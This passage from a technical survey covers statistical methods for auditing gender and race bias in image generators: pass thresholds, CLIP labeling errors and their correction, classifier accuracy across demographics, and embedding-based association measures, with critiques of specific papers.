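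*INFELM*, an audit of nine image generators by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), provides one of the two clearest examples of a threshold. It allows the rates for two groups to differ by at most $\epsilon$, and most of the models failed this criterion. The paper sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2 to express the four-fifths rule, but that rule is different because it requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. A split of 60% to 40% meets the paper's criterion, with a difference of 0.2, but fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of only 0.67. The most uneven split the four-fifths rule allows is about 56% to 44%.

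The other example, *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024), requires every group to reappear within $\beta$ relevant images. With $K$ groups, this limits the difference between any two long-run shares to $1-K/\beta$. For two groups and a $\beta$ of 10, the limit is 0.8, so a 90–10 split can pass. Yet a generator that picks men and women at random with equal probability will eventually fail, because any ten images in a row have a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing no women. Cheng and colleagues therefore monitor the output and add an instruction to the prompt when a group is nearly overdue.

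A pass rule also has to account for sampling error. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, criticise comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold, because this treats a group with five examples like one with five thousand. They use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error, for large groups and a Bayesian estimate that stays valid at any sample size for small ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the same two methods as a replacement for ad hoc thresholds.

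An auditor can't simply use a test for discrimination as a pass rule, though. If "no significant gap" counts as a pass, they can pass almost any generator by generating only a few images. It is safer to require the whole confidence interval to lie within the tolerance and to call the result undecided when the interval crosses the boundary.

In the pharmacist example, 60% men in 400 images gives a 95% interval of 55.2% to 64.8%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and treating the references as exact, the generator fails against equal shares, the workforce and the training images. The result against the pharmacy photographs is undecided because the interval extends below the acceptable range of 57% to 67%. If the share stayed at 60%, about 1,025 images would be enough for the generator to pass against the photographs.

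The reference may also have sampling error. If the 62% comes from only 400 photographs, the margin of error for the difference between the two sets is 6.8 points, and generating more images cannot bring it below 4.8. Since the observed gap is 2 points, the auditor would need more photographs before the generator could pass.

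## Counting people by CLIP label and correcting for its errors

The margins of error in the pharmacist example cover only sampling. They are valid only if all 400 labels are right, and generating more images doesn't make the labels more accurate. In the most common type of audit, CLIP labels each image with the closer of two phrases, and the auditor simply counts the labels. Dehdashtian and colleagues used labels instead of probabilities because an image's similarities to the two phrases are often nearly equal, so accurate probabilities would have required tuning a temperature.

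Counts based on CLIP labels contain errors because CLIP assigns a gender label even when nobody's gender is visible in the image, and because it sometimes picks the wrong phrase for a clearly visible person.

### Seven detectors and 6,000 images

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* They wrote 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", covering 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and ten each of activities, objects and places. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each generated 20 images per prompt, 6,000 in all. Two annotators independently labelled every image, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.86), then discussed their disagreements.

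The annotators couldn't determine a gender in 12.48% of the images. Some showed several people, some showed nobody, and some showed a person from behind. The share was 18.3% for SDXL and 7.2% for SD3, so unusable images can distort a comparison between generators as well as the count for a single generator.

The main measure takes the imbalance for each prompt and averages it over the set of prompts $P$:

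$$B=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{|m_p-f_p|}{m_p+f_p}$$

Here $m_p$ and $f_p$ are the numbers of men and women in the images for prompt $p$. The score is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender. It ignores the direction of each imbalance. Dreamlike's usable images show 56% men overall, which is fairly balanced, but it scores 0.631 because its programmers are all men and 90% of its lawyers are women. (The other two generators drew lawyers almost entirely as men.)

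Lyu and colleagues then ran seven existing detectors on the same images. Three use CLIP. The other four are BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures; Face++, a commercial service; and FairFace and MiVOLO, which are networks trained to classify people. The last row of the table shows the repaired pipeline that Lyu and colleagues built afterwards.

| Labels from | Score, SDXL | Score, SD3 | Score, Dreamlike | Usable images kept | Unusable images rejected | Gender accuracy |
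|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 | – | – | – |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 | 100% | 0% | 95.5% |
| CLIP, 90% confidence | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 | 19.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| CLIP with an "uncertain" option | 0.813 | 0.764 | 0.718 | 66.2% | 45.1% | 78.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.662 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 96.6% |
| Face++ | 0.768 | – | 0.594 | 97.9% | 71.2% | 91.6% |
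| MiVOLO | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 | 98.9% | 15.0% | 94.0% |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 | 98.4% | 71.6% | 95.8% |
| Repaired pipeline | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.628 | 97.5% | 82.9% | 97.1% |

Plain CLIP understates the bias of all three generators by 4% to 9%, partly because it mislabels some people. In 95 of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator, all the usable images show men, so the true score is 1 and mistakes can only lower it. CLIP labels 97.45% of men correctly, so the expected score for such a prompt is about 0.95. CLIP also has to label unusable images, which can lower the score too. If 16 of 20 images show men, the other four show nobody, and CLIP labels two of those four as men and two as women, the score falls from 1 to 0.8.

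Lyu and colleagues emphasise that CLIP deviated from the human result by up to seven times as much as FairFace did. This is true for SD3 (3.97% against 0.55%), but CLIP was slightly closer than FairFace to the human result for Dreamlike.

An average can also be right because its errors cancel. MiVOLO's overall score for SDXL is within 1% of the human score. But Lyu and colleagues also compared the results prompt by prompt, on a scale from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men). MiVOLO was off by 0.158 on average, more than plain CLIP (0.137) or FairFace (0.092). An auditor who wants to know which occupations are skewed needs the prompt-by-prompt comparison.

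### Why keeping only confident labels can backfire

Discarding uncertain labels can still leave the bias estimate wrong. The 90% version in the table first removes images without a detectable face, then those CLIP labels with a probability below 90%. Seshadri and colleagues used this rule to compare Stable Diffusion with its training data. The remaining labels are 98.2% accurate, but the rule overstates Dreamlike's bias by 27% and moves it from the least biased of the three generators to the second most biased.

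Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of usable images. The rule keeps only about 1,000 of 5,251 (19%), an average of 3.3 for each combination of prompt and generator. Much of the damage comes from the formula for the score, which gives higher values when there are few images. Three images can't be split evenly, so even a perfectly balanced generator would score 0.5 on average with three images per prompt. With 20 images it would still score 0.18, so the human scores in the table are somewhat inflated too and aren't comparable with scores from an audit that used 100 images per prompt.

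Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images per prompt, so this inflation would have affected their results much less. But a larger sample doesn't help if the filter removes one gender more often than the other. Suppose half the images show women, and CLIP's confidence is high enough to keep 30% of the men but only 15% of the women. The remaining images will show two men for every woman, even if every label is correct.

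The version with an "uncertain" option fails differently. It drops images that fit "a photo of an object" better than "a photo of a person", then offers CLIP a third description, "A photo of a person with an uncertain gender". It discards a third of the usable images and labels only 37% of the remaining women correctly. To CLIP, the third description is another phrase with its own offset, not an instruction to abstain. This version's descriptions of men and women also differ from the usual ones.

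The repaired pipeline, CLIP-Enhance, separates the decision to count an image from the decision about gender. It has four steps:

1. A face detector removes images without a clear face.
2. An object detector, YOLOv8, draws a box around each person. The program removes the image if the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest.
3. The program crops the image to the main person.
4. CLIP compares the crop with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female".

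The resulting scores are within 0.5% to 1.2% of the human ones, and the average error per prompt falls to between 0.05 and 0.07. However, Lyu and colleagues tested the pipeline on the same 6,000 images whose failures they had studied to design it, so it may do less well on new ones. It also lets through 17% of the unusable images.

Removing images changes what the audit measures, even if the filter works perfectly. Men appear in 84% of SDXL's usable images, but only 82% of its images are usable, so men make up 69% of the total. The filter also removes more cleaners than bankers if cleaners more often appear from behind. An audit should therefore report how many images it removed for each generator and prompt.

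### Correcting a count for known error rates

Filtering can't fix wrong labels on usable images, but an auditor who knows how often they occur can correct the total. Let $p$ be the true share of men, $a$ the probability that CLIP labels a man correctly, and $b$ the probability that it labels a woman correctly. CLIP's "man" labels come from two groups: the men it gets right, with share $pa$, and the women it gets wrong, with share $(1-p)(1-b)$. The observed share $q$ is therefore

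$$q=pa+(1-p)(1-b)$$

Lyu and colleagues found accuracies of 97.45% for men and 90.15% for women. With these values, a true share of 70% gives

$$q=0.70\times0.9745+0.30\times0.0985\approx0.712$$

Here are the results for other shares:

| True share of men | Share labelled "man" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 36.1% |
| 50% | 53.7% |
| 70% | 71.2% |
| 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 100% | 97.5% |

The errors nearly cancel when the share of men is 70% and cancel exactly at 79.4%, where CLIP mistakes as many men for women as women for men. They matter most for occupations in which the generator draws mainly women. A set of nurse images with no men would appear to be a tenth male. Differences between prompts or generators also shrink by 12.4%, because the observed share rises by 0.876 percentage points for each point the true share rises.

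Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{q-(1-b)}{a+b-1}$$

If CLIP labels 71.2% of the images "man", the corrected estimate is (0.712 − 0.0985)/0.876, or 70%. Dividing by 0.876 also magnifies sampling error. For an observed 71% in 100 images, the margin of error grows from 8.9 to 10.2 points. If $a+b$ is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information and the correction mostly magnifies noise.

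The same method works for more than two categories. The auditor arranges the error rates in a matrix $A$, in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the probability that CLIP gives label $i$ to a person in category $j$. The observed shares are then $q=Ap$, where $p$ is the vector of true shares, and the auditor solves for $p$.

### CLEAM

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, turned this correction into a method called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement) and added a confidence interval. Each generated image has one of four outcomes, since the person belongs to one of two classes and the label is either right or wrong. The counts of these outcomes follow a multinomial distribution, which is close to a normal distribution for large samples. They derive from this that the share of images with a given label is approximately normally distributed around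 $q$.

In practice, they classify 30 batches of 400 images, calculate the label share for each batch, and take the mean $\bar q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$ of the 30 shares. Putting $\bar q$ into the correction formula gives the estimate. With $S$ batches, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\bar q\pm1.96\,\sigma_q/\sqrt S-(1-b)}{a+b-1}$$

(Their expanded formula for the theoretical variance adds a covariance term that it should subtract. The interval avoids the problem because it uses the measured spread.)

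To test the method, Teo and colleagues labelled generated images by hand and released them as a dataset called GenData. They also built stand-ins for generators by drawing CelebA photographs in known proportions. These are some of the results, with each share referring to one of the attribute's two classes:

| Images and attribute | Accuracy on the two classes | True share | Uncorrected | Corrected |
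|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, black hair, first classifier | 86.9%, 88.5% | 64.3% | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| StyleGAN2, black hair, second classifier | 83.4%, 91.6% | 64.3% | 56.6% | 64.4% |
| CelebA, "young" | 74.9%, 85.2% | 90% | 69.0% | 90.5% |
| CelebA, "young" | 74.9%, 85.2% | 50% | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| CelebA, "attractive" | 78.0%, 80.7% | 90% | 73.0% | 90.8% |

The two classifiers for black hair have almost the same average accuracy, about 88%, but the second gives a much worse count because its errors are less evenly divided. A paper that reports only overall accuracy therefore omits what an auditor needs to correct the count. The correction worked well even for the "young" classifier, whose raw count was 21 points too low.

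The classifiers in the table are ordinary trained networks. The formula needs only the two accuracies, so it also applies to CLIP. Teo and colleagues tested it with CLIP's labels too, on images from GANs and diffusion models.

One of their checks fits the model poorly. For gender at a true share of 90%, the model predicts that 88.1% of the images will get the matching label. The measured average was 88.1% with 30 batches but 85.5% with 20. Chance alone shouldn't produce such a large difference in 8,000 images. The paper attributes it to using fewer batches, but that should widen the uncertainty without shifting the average this much.

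Teo and colleagues also use their results to question reported progress in making generators fairer. In one comparison, a new method's improvement over an older one was equivalent to reducing the larger group's share from 57.6% to 57.4%. That is a relative change of about 0.3%, while the smallest classifier error in their main tests was about 5%, so the improvement may come entirely from labeling errors.

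### When the error rates don't transfer

The correction assumes that $a$ and $b$ are known and that they hold for the images in the audit. CLEAM's interval doesn't account for uncertainty in either assumption. If an auditor estimates the accuracy for women from 100 labelled images and gets 90%, the plausible range is roughly 85% to 95%. With 36.1% of the audit's images labelled "man", the corrected share of men could then range from 26% to 34%, not counting sampling error in the audit itself.

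Using error rates from other images is riskier still. *EquiSteer* reports that CLIP labelled 0.7% of 1,000 images of nurses from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as men. *EquiSteer* used the same CLIP checkpoint as Lyu and colleagues and almost the same two phrases, but applying their error rates to its result gives an impossible −10% men. CLIP labelled fewer than 1% of the images as men, so it can't have mistaken 10% of the women for men. Its error rate for female nurses from this generator must be below Lyu and colleagues' average, which covers 100 prompts and three other generators.

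An auditor could replace the negative value with zero, which would be nearly right for nurses. The same mismatch is harder to notice when the estimate is in the middle of the range. Suppose that 30% of a generator's mechanics are women and that CLIP labels only 80% of those women correctly, perhaps because it associates the job with men. CLIP would label 26% of the images "woman". Correcting with the average error rates would raise this only to 27%, which is plausible enough that the auditor would have no reason to suspect an error.

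Error rates also differ between generators. *EquiSteer* compared CLIP's labels with those of GPT-4o, a vision-language model, and found that CLIP recognised 79% of the people with eyeglasses in images from the generator SANA but only 48% in images from SDXL. If 60% of SDXL's people wore glasses and CLIP made no false detections, CLIP would count 29%, and correcting that figure with SANA's rate would raise it only to 36%.

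Image style probably affects accuracy too. Lyu and colleagues asked for "one real person" to avoid cartoons and stick figures, so their accuracies don't apply to an audit of illustrations.

The safest error rates come from the audit's own images. An auditor can have people label a random subset and use it to adjust CLIP's overall count:

$$\hat p=q_{\text{all}}+\big(h_{\text{subset}}-q_{\text{subset}}\big)$$

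Here $q$ is the share according to CLIP and $h$ the share according to the annotators. Suppose CLIP labels 60% of 2,000 images "man". In a random subset of 200, CLIP labels 61% "man" and people label 64% "man". The adjusted estimate is 63%. If CLIP and the annotators disagree on 5% of the images, the margin of error is about 4 points, compared with nearly 7 points for the 200 human labels alone. The auditor doesn't need accuracy figures from another study, but the subset has to include every prompt if the auditor wants to correct each one separately. The advantage disappears when CLIP and people disagree about a large share of the images, as they usually do for race.

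### Gender, race and eyeglasses in recent checks

Four papers from 2026 compare CLIP's labels with a known or human answer. In *EquiSteer*, two annotators labelled 600 images of people in eight professions, generated by SDXL and SANA. The prompts didn't mention race, gender or glasses, although the method under test had steered half of the images towards a more even mix. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested CLIP on real photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. (The FairFace classifier is a network trained on this collection.)

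The other two papers treat the gender and race named in the prompt as the correct labels. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) generated images of groups such as "three Black women" with FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and cropped out 1,832 faces. For an earlier test, in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), they generated single portraits with FLUX.1 for every combination of two genders and six racial categories.

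| Test of CLIP | Race categories | Gender correct | Race correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EquiSteer*, against two annotators | 5 | 97–100% | 48–55% |
| Onoda and colleagues, real photographs | 5 | – | 76.7% |
| Sambandham and Schön, single portraits | 6 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Sambandham and Schön, faces from groups | 4 | 99.9% | 95.3% |

CLIP's gender labels are more accurate in the two tests by Sambandham and Schön than in the work of Lyu and colleagues, who found 95.5% accuracy. Lyu and colleagues used harder images, since their prompts include places and objects as well as professions, while the prompts in the other two tests state the gender.

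Even for gender, the choice of classifier can change the result of an audit. Onoda and colleagues measured how close images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium came to equal gender shares for 200 occupations. Their scores correspond to a split of about 51 to 49 with CLIP and about 59 to 41 with the FairFace classifier. FairFace's count excludes images without a detected face, but those are only about 4% of the total, too few to explain the whole difference.

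Accuracy for race ranges from about 50% to 95% for several reasons, the first of which is the choice of categories. The test with 95.3% accuracy includes only White, Black, Asian and Indian people. Adding Latino and Middle Eastern people introduces the distinctions that are hardest for classifiers. In Onoda and colleagues' test of 500 White faces, CLIP labelled only 51.6% "White" and 42.4% "Latino".

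CLIP's overall accuracy also depends on the composition of the test set. Onoda and colleagues' 76.7% is an average over five equally large groups, and CLIP must have recognised about 83% of the faces in the four groups other than White. In a set that was 80% White, the same error rates would give an overall accuracy of only 58%. The unmodified generators in *EquiSteer* produced mainly images of White people, the group that CLIP recognises least well.

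Prompts that name a race also make the task easier. A generator asked for "a Black woman" tends to draw someone who clearly fits the description, but one asked for "a technician" may draw someone whom observers would classify differently. The test is also somewhat circular, because FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use CLIP text encoders to interpret the prompt. The circularity can't be the main explanation, since the FairFace classifier, which doesn't use CLIP, scored 95.7% on the faces from groups.

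How well classifiers agree depends on the images. On the faces from groups, every pair among CLIP, FairFace and a third classifier, DeepFace, had a kappa of at least 0.85. Onoda and colleagues compared CLIP, FairFace and a vision-language model on pictures of people in various occupations, with no race in the prompt, and the kappa for race was only 0.37 to 0.45. All three gave the same label to only 14% to 26% of the people FairFace labelled Indian or Latino. An accuracy of 95% on prompts that name a race therefore provides little assurance of accuracy on prompts like "a technician", which are the kind most bias audits use.

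Wording probably accounts for part of the range as well. Onoda and colleagues averaged six to eight phrases per category, including "a photo of a Caucasian person", and chose them using separate labelled photographs. *EquiSteer* used a single phrase like "A photo of a white doctor". CLIP labelled as White 26% of the people GPT-4o had labelled White in SDXL's images, and 5% in SANA's. The word "white" may be a poor description of race for CLIP, as "black" was when CLIP matched it to a silhouette.

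An error rate this high makes the correction too unreliable to use. If CLIP labels 5% of White people "White" and never uses that label for anyone else, the corrected estimate for 100 images is 60 White people when three get the label and 80 when four do.

Human labels for race are less certain too. *EquiSteer*'s two annotators agreed on race for about 80% of the images, and on gender and glasses for nearly 100%. GPT-4o agreed with one annotator on 95% and with the other on 83% to 86%, so a classifier's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels the test uses.

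For eyeglasses, CLIP agreed with the annotators on 68% to 69% of SDXL's images and 88% of SANA's. *EquiSteer* attributes the missed glasses to the comparison phrase, "A photo of a person", which fits people with and without glasses. A phrase offset causes this kind of threshold problem. The paper instead uses BLIP, a question-answering model, for its main eyeglasses results. Age and body type were also difficult. CLIP agreed with GPT-4o on 72% to 73% of the images for age, which was split into three categories, and on 54% to 56% for body type, where it often confused slim and average builds.

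These errors can distort a comparison of the same generator before and after a change. *EquiSteer* measures how far each group's share is from an equal share, on average. For race in SDXL, this distance fell from 0.145 to 0.095 (35%) with CLIP's labels and from 0.243 to 0.085 (65%) with GPT-4o's. The gap arose because CLIP's labels missed much of the original excess of White people, and therefore much of the improvement.

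*EquiSteer* concludes that CLIP's results are conservative for every attribute, but its figures include one small exception. For age in SANA, the reduction was 76% when measured with CLIP and 74% with GPT-4o. The direction of the error also depends on the images. If a generator already drew equal shares, CLIP labels would undercount White people, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the generator was biased.

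### Perceived categories

Even a perfectly accurate label describes only how a generated person looks to an observer, and only in terms of a fixed list of options. Onoda and colleagues therefore use the terms "perceived race" and "perceived gender" throughout.

The choice of categories depends partly on what classifiers can distinguish. Sambandham and Schön dropped the Latino and Middle Eastern categories after *Embedding Arithmetic* showed that FairFace often labelled both groups Indian. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but people who look Latino or Middle Eastern are now either left out of the count or counted as another group. FairFace gave no usable label to 2.5% of the faces from groups because it placed them in one of the dropped categories, while CLIP labelled every face.

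Onoda and colleagues keep Latino as a category but have none for Middle Eastern. When FairFace assigns probability to "Middle Eastern", they delete it and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. A face with a 70% probability of "Middle Eastern", 20% of "White" and 10% of "Latino" therefore counts as White.

Gender labels are limited in the same way. Lyu and colleagues gave their annotators a separate category for cases outside the guidelines, such as people who appeared non-binary, but their final data labels every image as male, female or unusable. An image of an androgynous-looking person could therefore be labeled unusable, just like an image with no people in it. All seven detectors could output only two genders, so their counts can't show whether a generator ever draws anyone who looks non-binary.

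## Comparing groups of images by distance between embeddings

Some audits compare groups of images by the distance between their embeddings, without labeling each image. If a generator's images of "a nurse" are closer to its images of "a female nurse" than to those of "a male nurse", its default nurse presumably looks more like a woman. Nobody has to decide each person's gender, so the audit can keep images of androgynous people and people seen from behind. However, CLIP embeddings also reflect other features of an image, such as the clothes, the room and the style, and any of these can bring two groups closer together.

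### Neutral and specified prompts

Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, automated this comparison for any prompt. A GPT-3 language model reads the prompt, lists ways in which the pictures might be biased, such as gender or age, and writes counterfactual prompts that each change one thing. The generator then makes 48 images for every prompt. For the CLIP version of the score, the program embeds all the images and averages the cosine similarity over every pair of one neutral and one counterfactual image:

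$$\text{CAS}^{\text{CLIP}}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_i\cdot y_j=\bar x\cdot\bar y$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the embeddings of the neutral and counterfactual images, all of length 1, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their averages. The average of the 2,304 comparisons between two sets of 48 images therefore depends only on the two average embeddings.

The score is biased toward whichever counterfactual set is more uniform. Suppose pairs of pictures of female nurses have an average similarity of 0.85, pairs of male nurses 0.80, and mixed pairs 0.75. If half of the pictures for "a nurse" show women, their average similarity is (0.85 + 0.75)/2 = 0.80 to the female set and (0.75 + 0.80)/2 = 0.775 to the male set, so the balanced generator appears to lean female. The two similarities are equal only when a third of the nurses are women.

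Chinchure and colleagues summarise one type of bias by taking the mean absolute deviation of the scores, dividing it by the largest value possible for that number of counterfactuals, and taking the square root. For the balanced nurses this gives $\sqrt{0.0125/0.5}$, or about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Participants rated how strongly sets of ten images showed each of several social biases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of only +0.07 with the scores from the CLIP version. This test measures how well the scores rank different biases for the same prompt, such as whether gender or age is the bigger problem. Changing "young" to "old" may alter more of a picture than changing "man" to "woman", so raw distances are a poor way to rank the two. The test doesn't measure how well CLIP can tell which gender the default images of a nurse resemble.

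A second version of the score reached +0.51. It uses MiniGPT-v2, a model that answers questions about pictures, and compares how often each word appears in the model's answers and captions for the two sets. Chinchure and colleagues used this version to test 11 occupations. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average similarity was 0.56 to the male counterfactuals and 0.44 to the female ones, although images of teachers and librarians were more similar to the female ones. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the averages were 0.52 and 0.48.

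### Association tests

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people sort items into paired categories, such as "career" with "male". Researchers adapted it to word embeddings and then to images by replacing reaction times with cosine similarities. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, give the usual formulas. There are two groups of targets, $X$ and $Y$, and two groups of attributes, $A$ and $B$. Each target $w$ gets an association score:

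$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose $A$ contains pictures of men and $B$ pictures of women. Four pictures of engineers score 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.00, and four pictures of nurses score 0.02, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03. The averages are 0.03 and −0.01, and the standard deviation of all eight scores is 0.029, so $d$ is 0.04/0.029, or about 1.37. With groups of equal size, $d$ can't exceed 2.

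A permutation test checks whether chance could produce such a difference. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) describes shuffling the target labels 10,000 times, or using every possible arrangement if there are fewer, and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Eight pictures can form two groups of four in 70 ways. Only two of these, the original arrangement and the one that swaps the engineer at 0.00 with the nurse at 0.02, give the "engineers" a lead of 0.04 or more. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. It doubles to 5.7% if the auditor also counts differences in the opposite direction, so even a large effect can be doubtful in a small sample.

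*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) interprets an effect size of zero as the absence of bias. This interpretation misses a generator's general male default. If the generator draws every engineer and every nurse as a man, the two groups have similar scores and $d$ is close to zero.

In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to Stable Diffusion 2.1 with matched prompts. They generated pictures for "a person studying science", then replaced "person" with words such as "woman" and "man". Their score compares the neutral science pictures with pictures of men and women studying science, and does the same for art. Laboratory equipment appears in both the neutral and the gendered science pictures, so its effect largely cancels out.

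Their test linked careers to men and family to women ($d$ = 0.64, p < 0.001). For science and art, the effect was small and not significant ($d$ = 0.19, p = 0.20), and they concluded that the generator lacks this stereotype. But the test probably missed a real difference, because student raters in their own human check matched 75% of the science pictures and 30% of the art pictures with "male". With 20 pictures per concept, this 45-point gap is unlikely to be chance, and it is larger than the 35-point gap between careers and family.

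Effect sizes from different papers may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues divide by a "pooled" standard deviation. If that means the variation within each group, the effect size for the engineers and nurses would be 1.85 instead of 1.37. *I-CARE* (2026), which studies removing concepts from generators, averages each subject's embeddings over several random seeds before comparing them. In the formula for $d$, such averaging would shrink the denominator and make the same bias look larger.

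### The composite association score

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Measuring Bias in Multimodal Models*, add up four association scores, each averaged over the targets. The targets are either generated pictures, such as 20 images of nurses, or the prompt that produced them. The gender attributes are either 128 generated pictures of men and women or words such as "he" and "she". Combining these options gives the four scores, and a positive total means a closer association with men. These are some of the results for 28 prompts:

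| Target | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| Programmer | 0.068 | 0.013 |
| Nurse | −0.112 | −0.133 |
| Housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.104 |
| Cricket player | 0.112 | 0.053 |
| Gymnast | −0.072 | −0.080 |
| Using a make-up kit | −0.118 | −0.159 |
| Using a lathe | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| Snowboarding | 0.012 | −0.033 |

Each generator's scores had the expected sign for 27 of the 28 targets. The exceptions were the lathe for DALL-E 2 and snowboarding for Stable Diffusion. Mandal and colleagues report no significance test, so scores near zero may be noise.

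The composite is an odd measure of a generator because only two of its four parts use the pictures of nurses. The other two use the text of the prompt, and one of these compares it only with other text. A generator that drew equal numbers of male and female nurses could therefore still get a negative score because of CLIP's associations with the word "nurse".

Mandal and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion may be more biased than DALL-E 2, but their data gives little support for this. The average absolute score is 0.069 for DALL-E 2 and 0.068 for Stable Diffusion. Their summary table lists Stable Diffusion's average for female-associated occupations as −0.98, but the individual scores average −0.098. This error seems to have affected the overall average for female-associated terms, which the table lists as −0.30 instead of about −0.08.

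They also conclude that associations with women are stronger than associations with men. For DALL-E 2, the 14 targets chosen as typically female have an average score of −0.085, and the 14 chosen as typically male have an average of 0.053. But a score of zero isn't necessarily neutral, for the same reason that a contrast pair has an offset. Moving the neutral point only slightly, from zero to −0.016, would make the two averages equally strong.

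In the follow-up *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) averaged the scores over several CLIP checkpoints, arguing that CLIP adds no outside bias because both generators already use it. They also tried to separate the text encoder's bias from the bias added during image generation. One new measure divides the average of the two image-text scores by the text-only score. For gymnastics it reached 26 in both generators, although the composite score was only −0.06. The text-only score must have been close to zero, so dividing by it made a small association look like a very large amplification.

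### Centroids of generated faces

*When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Stable Diffusion 2.1 associates attractiveness with unrelated positive traits. The researchers generated 13,200 faces from prompts such as "Front photo of an intelligent Asian woman". Each prompt combined one of two genders and one of three racial categories with either no description or one of ten, including "attractive", "unattractive", "trustworthy" and "unhappy". For each combination, they averaged the CLIP embeddings of 200 images to get a centroid, then measured the straight-line distances between centroids.

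Among Asian and Black women, faces from positive prompts were closer to "attractive" faces, and faces from negative prompts were closer to "unattractive" ones. The pattern was weaker for men and inconsistent for White women, whose faces from positive prompts were sometimes closer to the "unattractive" faces.

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, added 13,200 faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and cropped every picture to the face. They averaged the distances between individual pictures instead of measuring the distance between centroids. Faces generated from positive descriptions were now closer to the "attractive" faces, and those from negative descriptions to the "unattractive" ones, for all six demographic groups in both generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, women generated without a description were also closer to the attractive group, while men were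 closer to the unattractive one.

The change from centroids to individual pictures matters more than it may seem. For squared distances, the relationship is exact:

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar x-\bar y\rVert^2+V_x+V_y$$

$V_x$ and $V_y$ are the average squared distances of the pictures in each group from their own centroid. A more varied group therefore has a larger average squared distance to any other group, even if the centroids stay the same. Suppose the centroid of the neutral faces is 0.50 from the attractive centroid and 0.48 from the unattractive one, and the spread $V$ is 0.20 for the attractive faces and 0.25 for the unattractive ones. If we leave out the neutral faces' own spread, which adds equally to both, the average squared distance is $0.50^2 + 0.20 = 0.45$ to the attractive faces and $0.48^2 + 0.25 \approx 0.48$ to the unattractive ones. The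 neutral faces are therefore closer to the unattractive faces when we compare centroids, but closer to the attractive faces when we average the squared distances between individual pictures.

This could affect the result for neutral women, since Doh and colleagues observed that faces from negative prompts varied more in age. But it can't explain the contrast between positive and negative descriptions, because the difference in spread is the same for both.

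The published p-values are also too small because the tests treat the distances as independent. Two groups of 200 pictures give 40,000 distances, and each picture contributes to 200 of them. Shuffling the labels of whole pictures, as in the association test, would avoid this problem.

### Clusters without identity labels

For *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) generated 2,040 portraits with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2, using prompts that combined 17 options for ethnicity with "woman", "man", "non-binary person" or "person". A clustering program sorted these portraits into 24 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. The researchers then generated portraits for 146 professions and assigned each portrait to one of the clusters.

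They used embeddings from BLIP, the question-answering model, rather than CLIP. BLIP processes each picture together with a question about the person's appearance, which kept the embedding focused on the person. They found this embedding suited the task better than one from CLIP's image encoder.

One cluster, in which prompts for White men were prominent, received 40.1% of all the profession portraits. To compare the generators with the United States workforce, Luccioni and colleagues grouped the professions by their share of women and added up the clusters in which the word "woman" was prominent:

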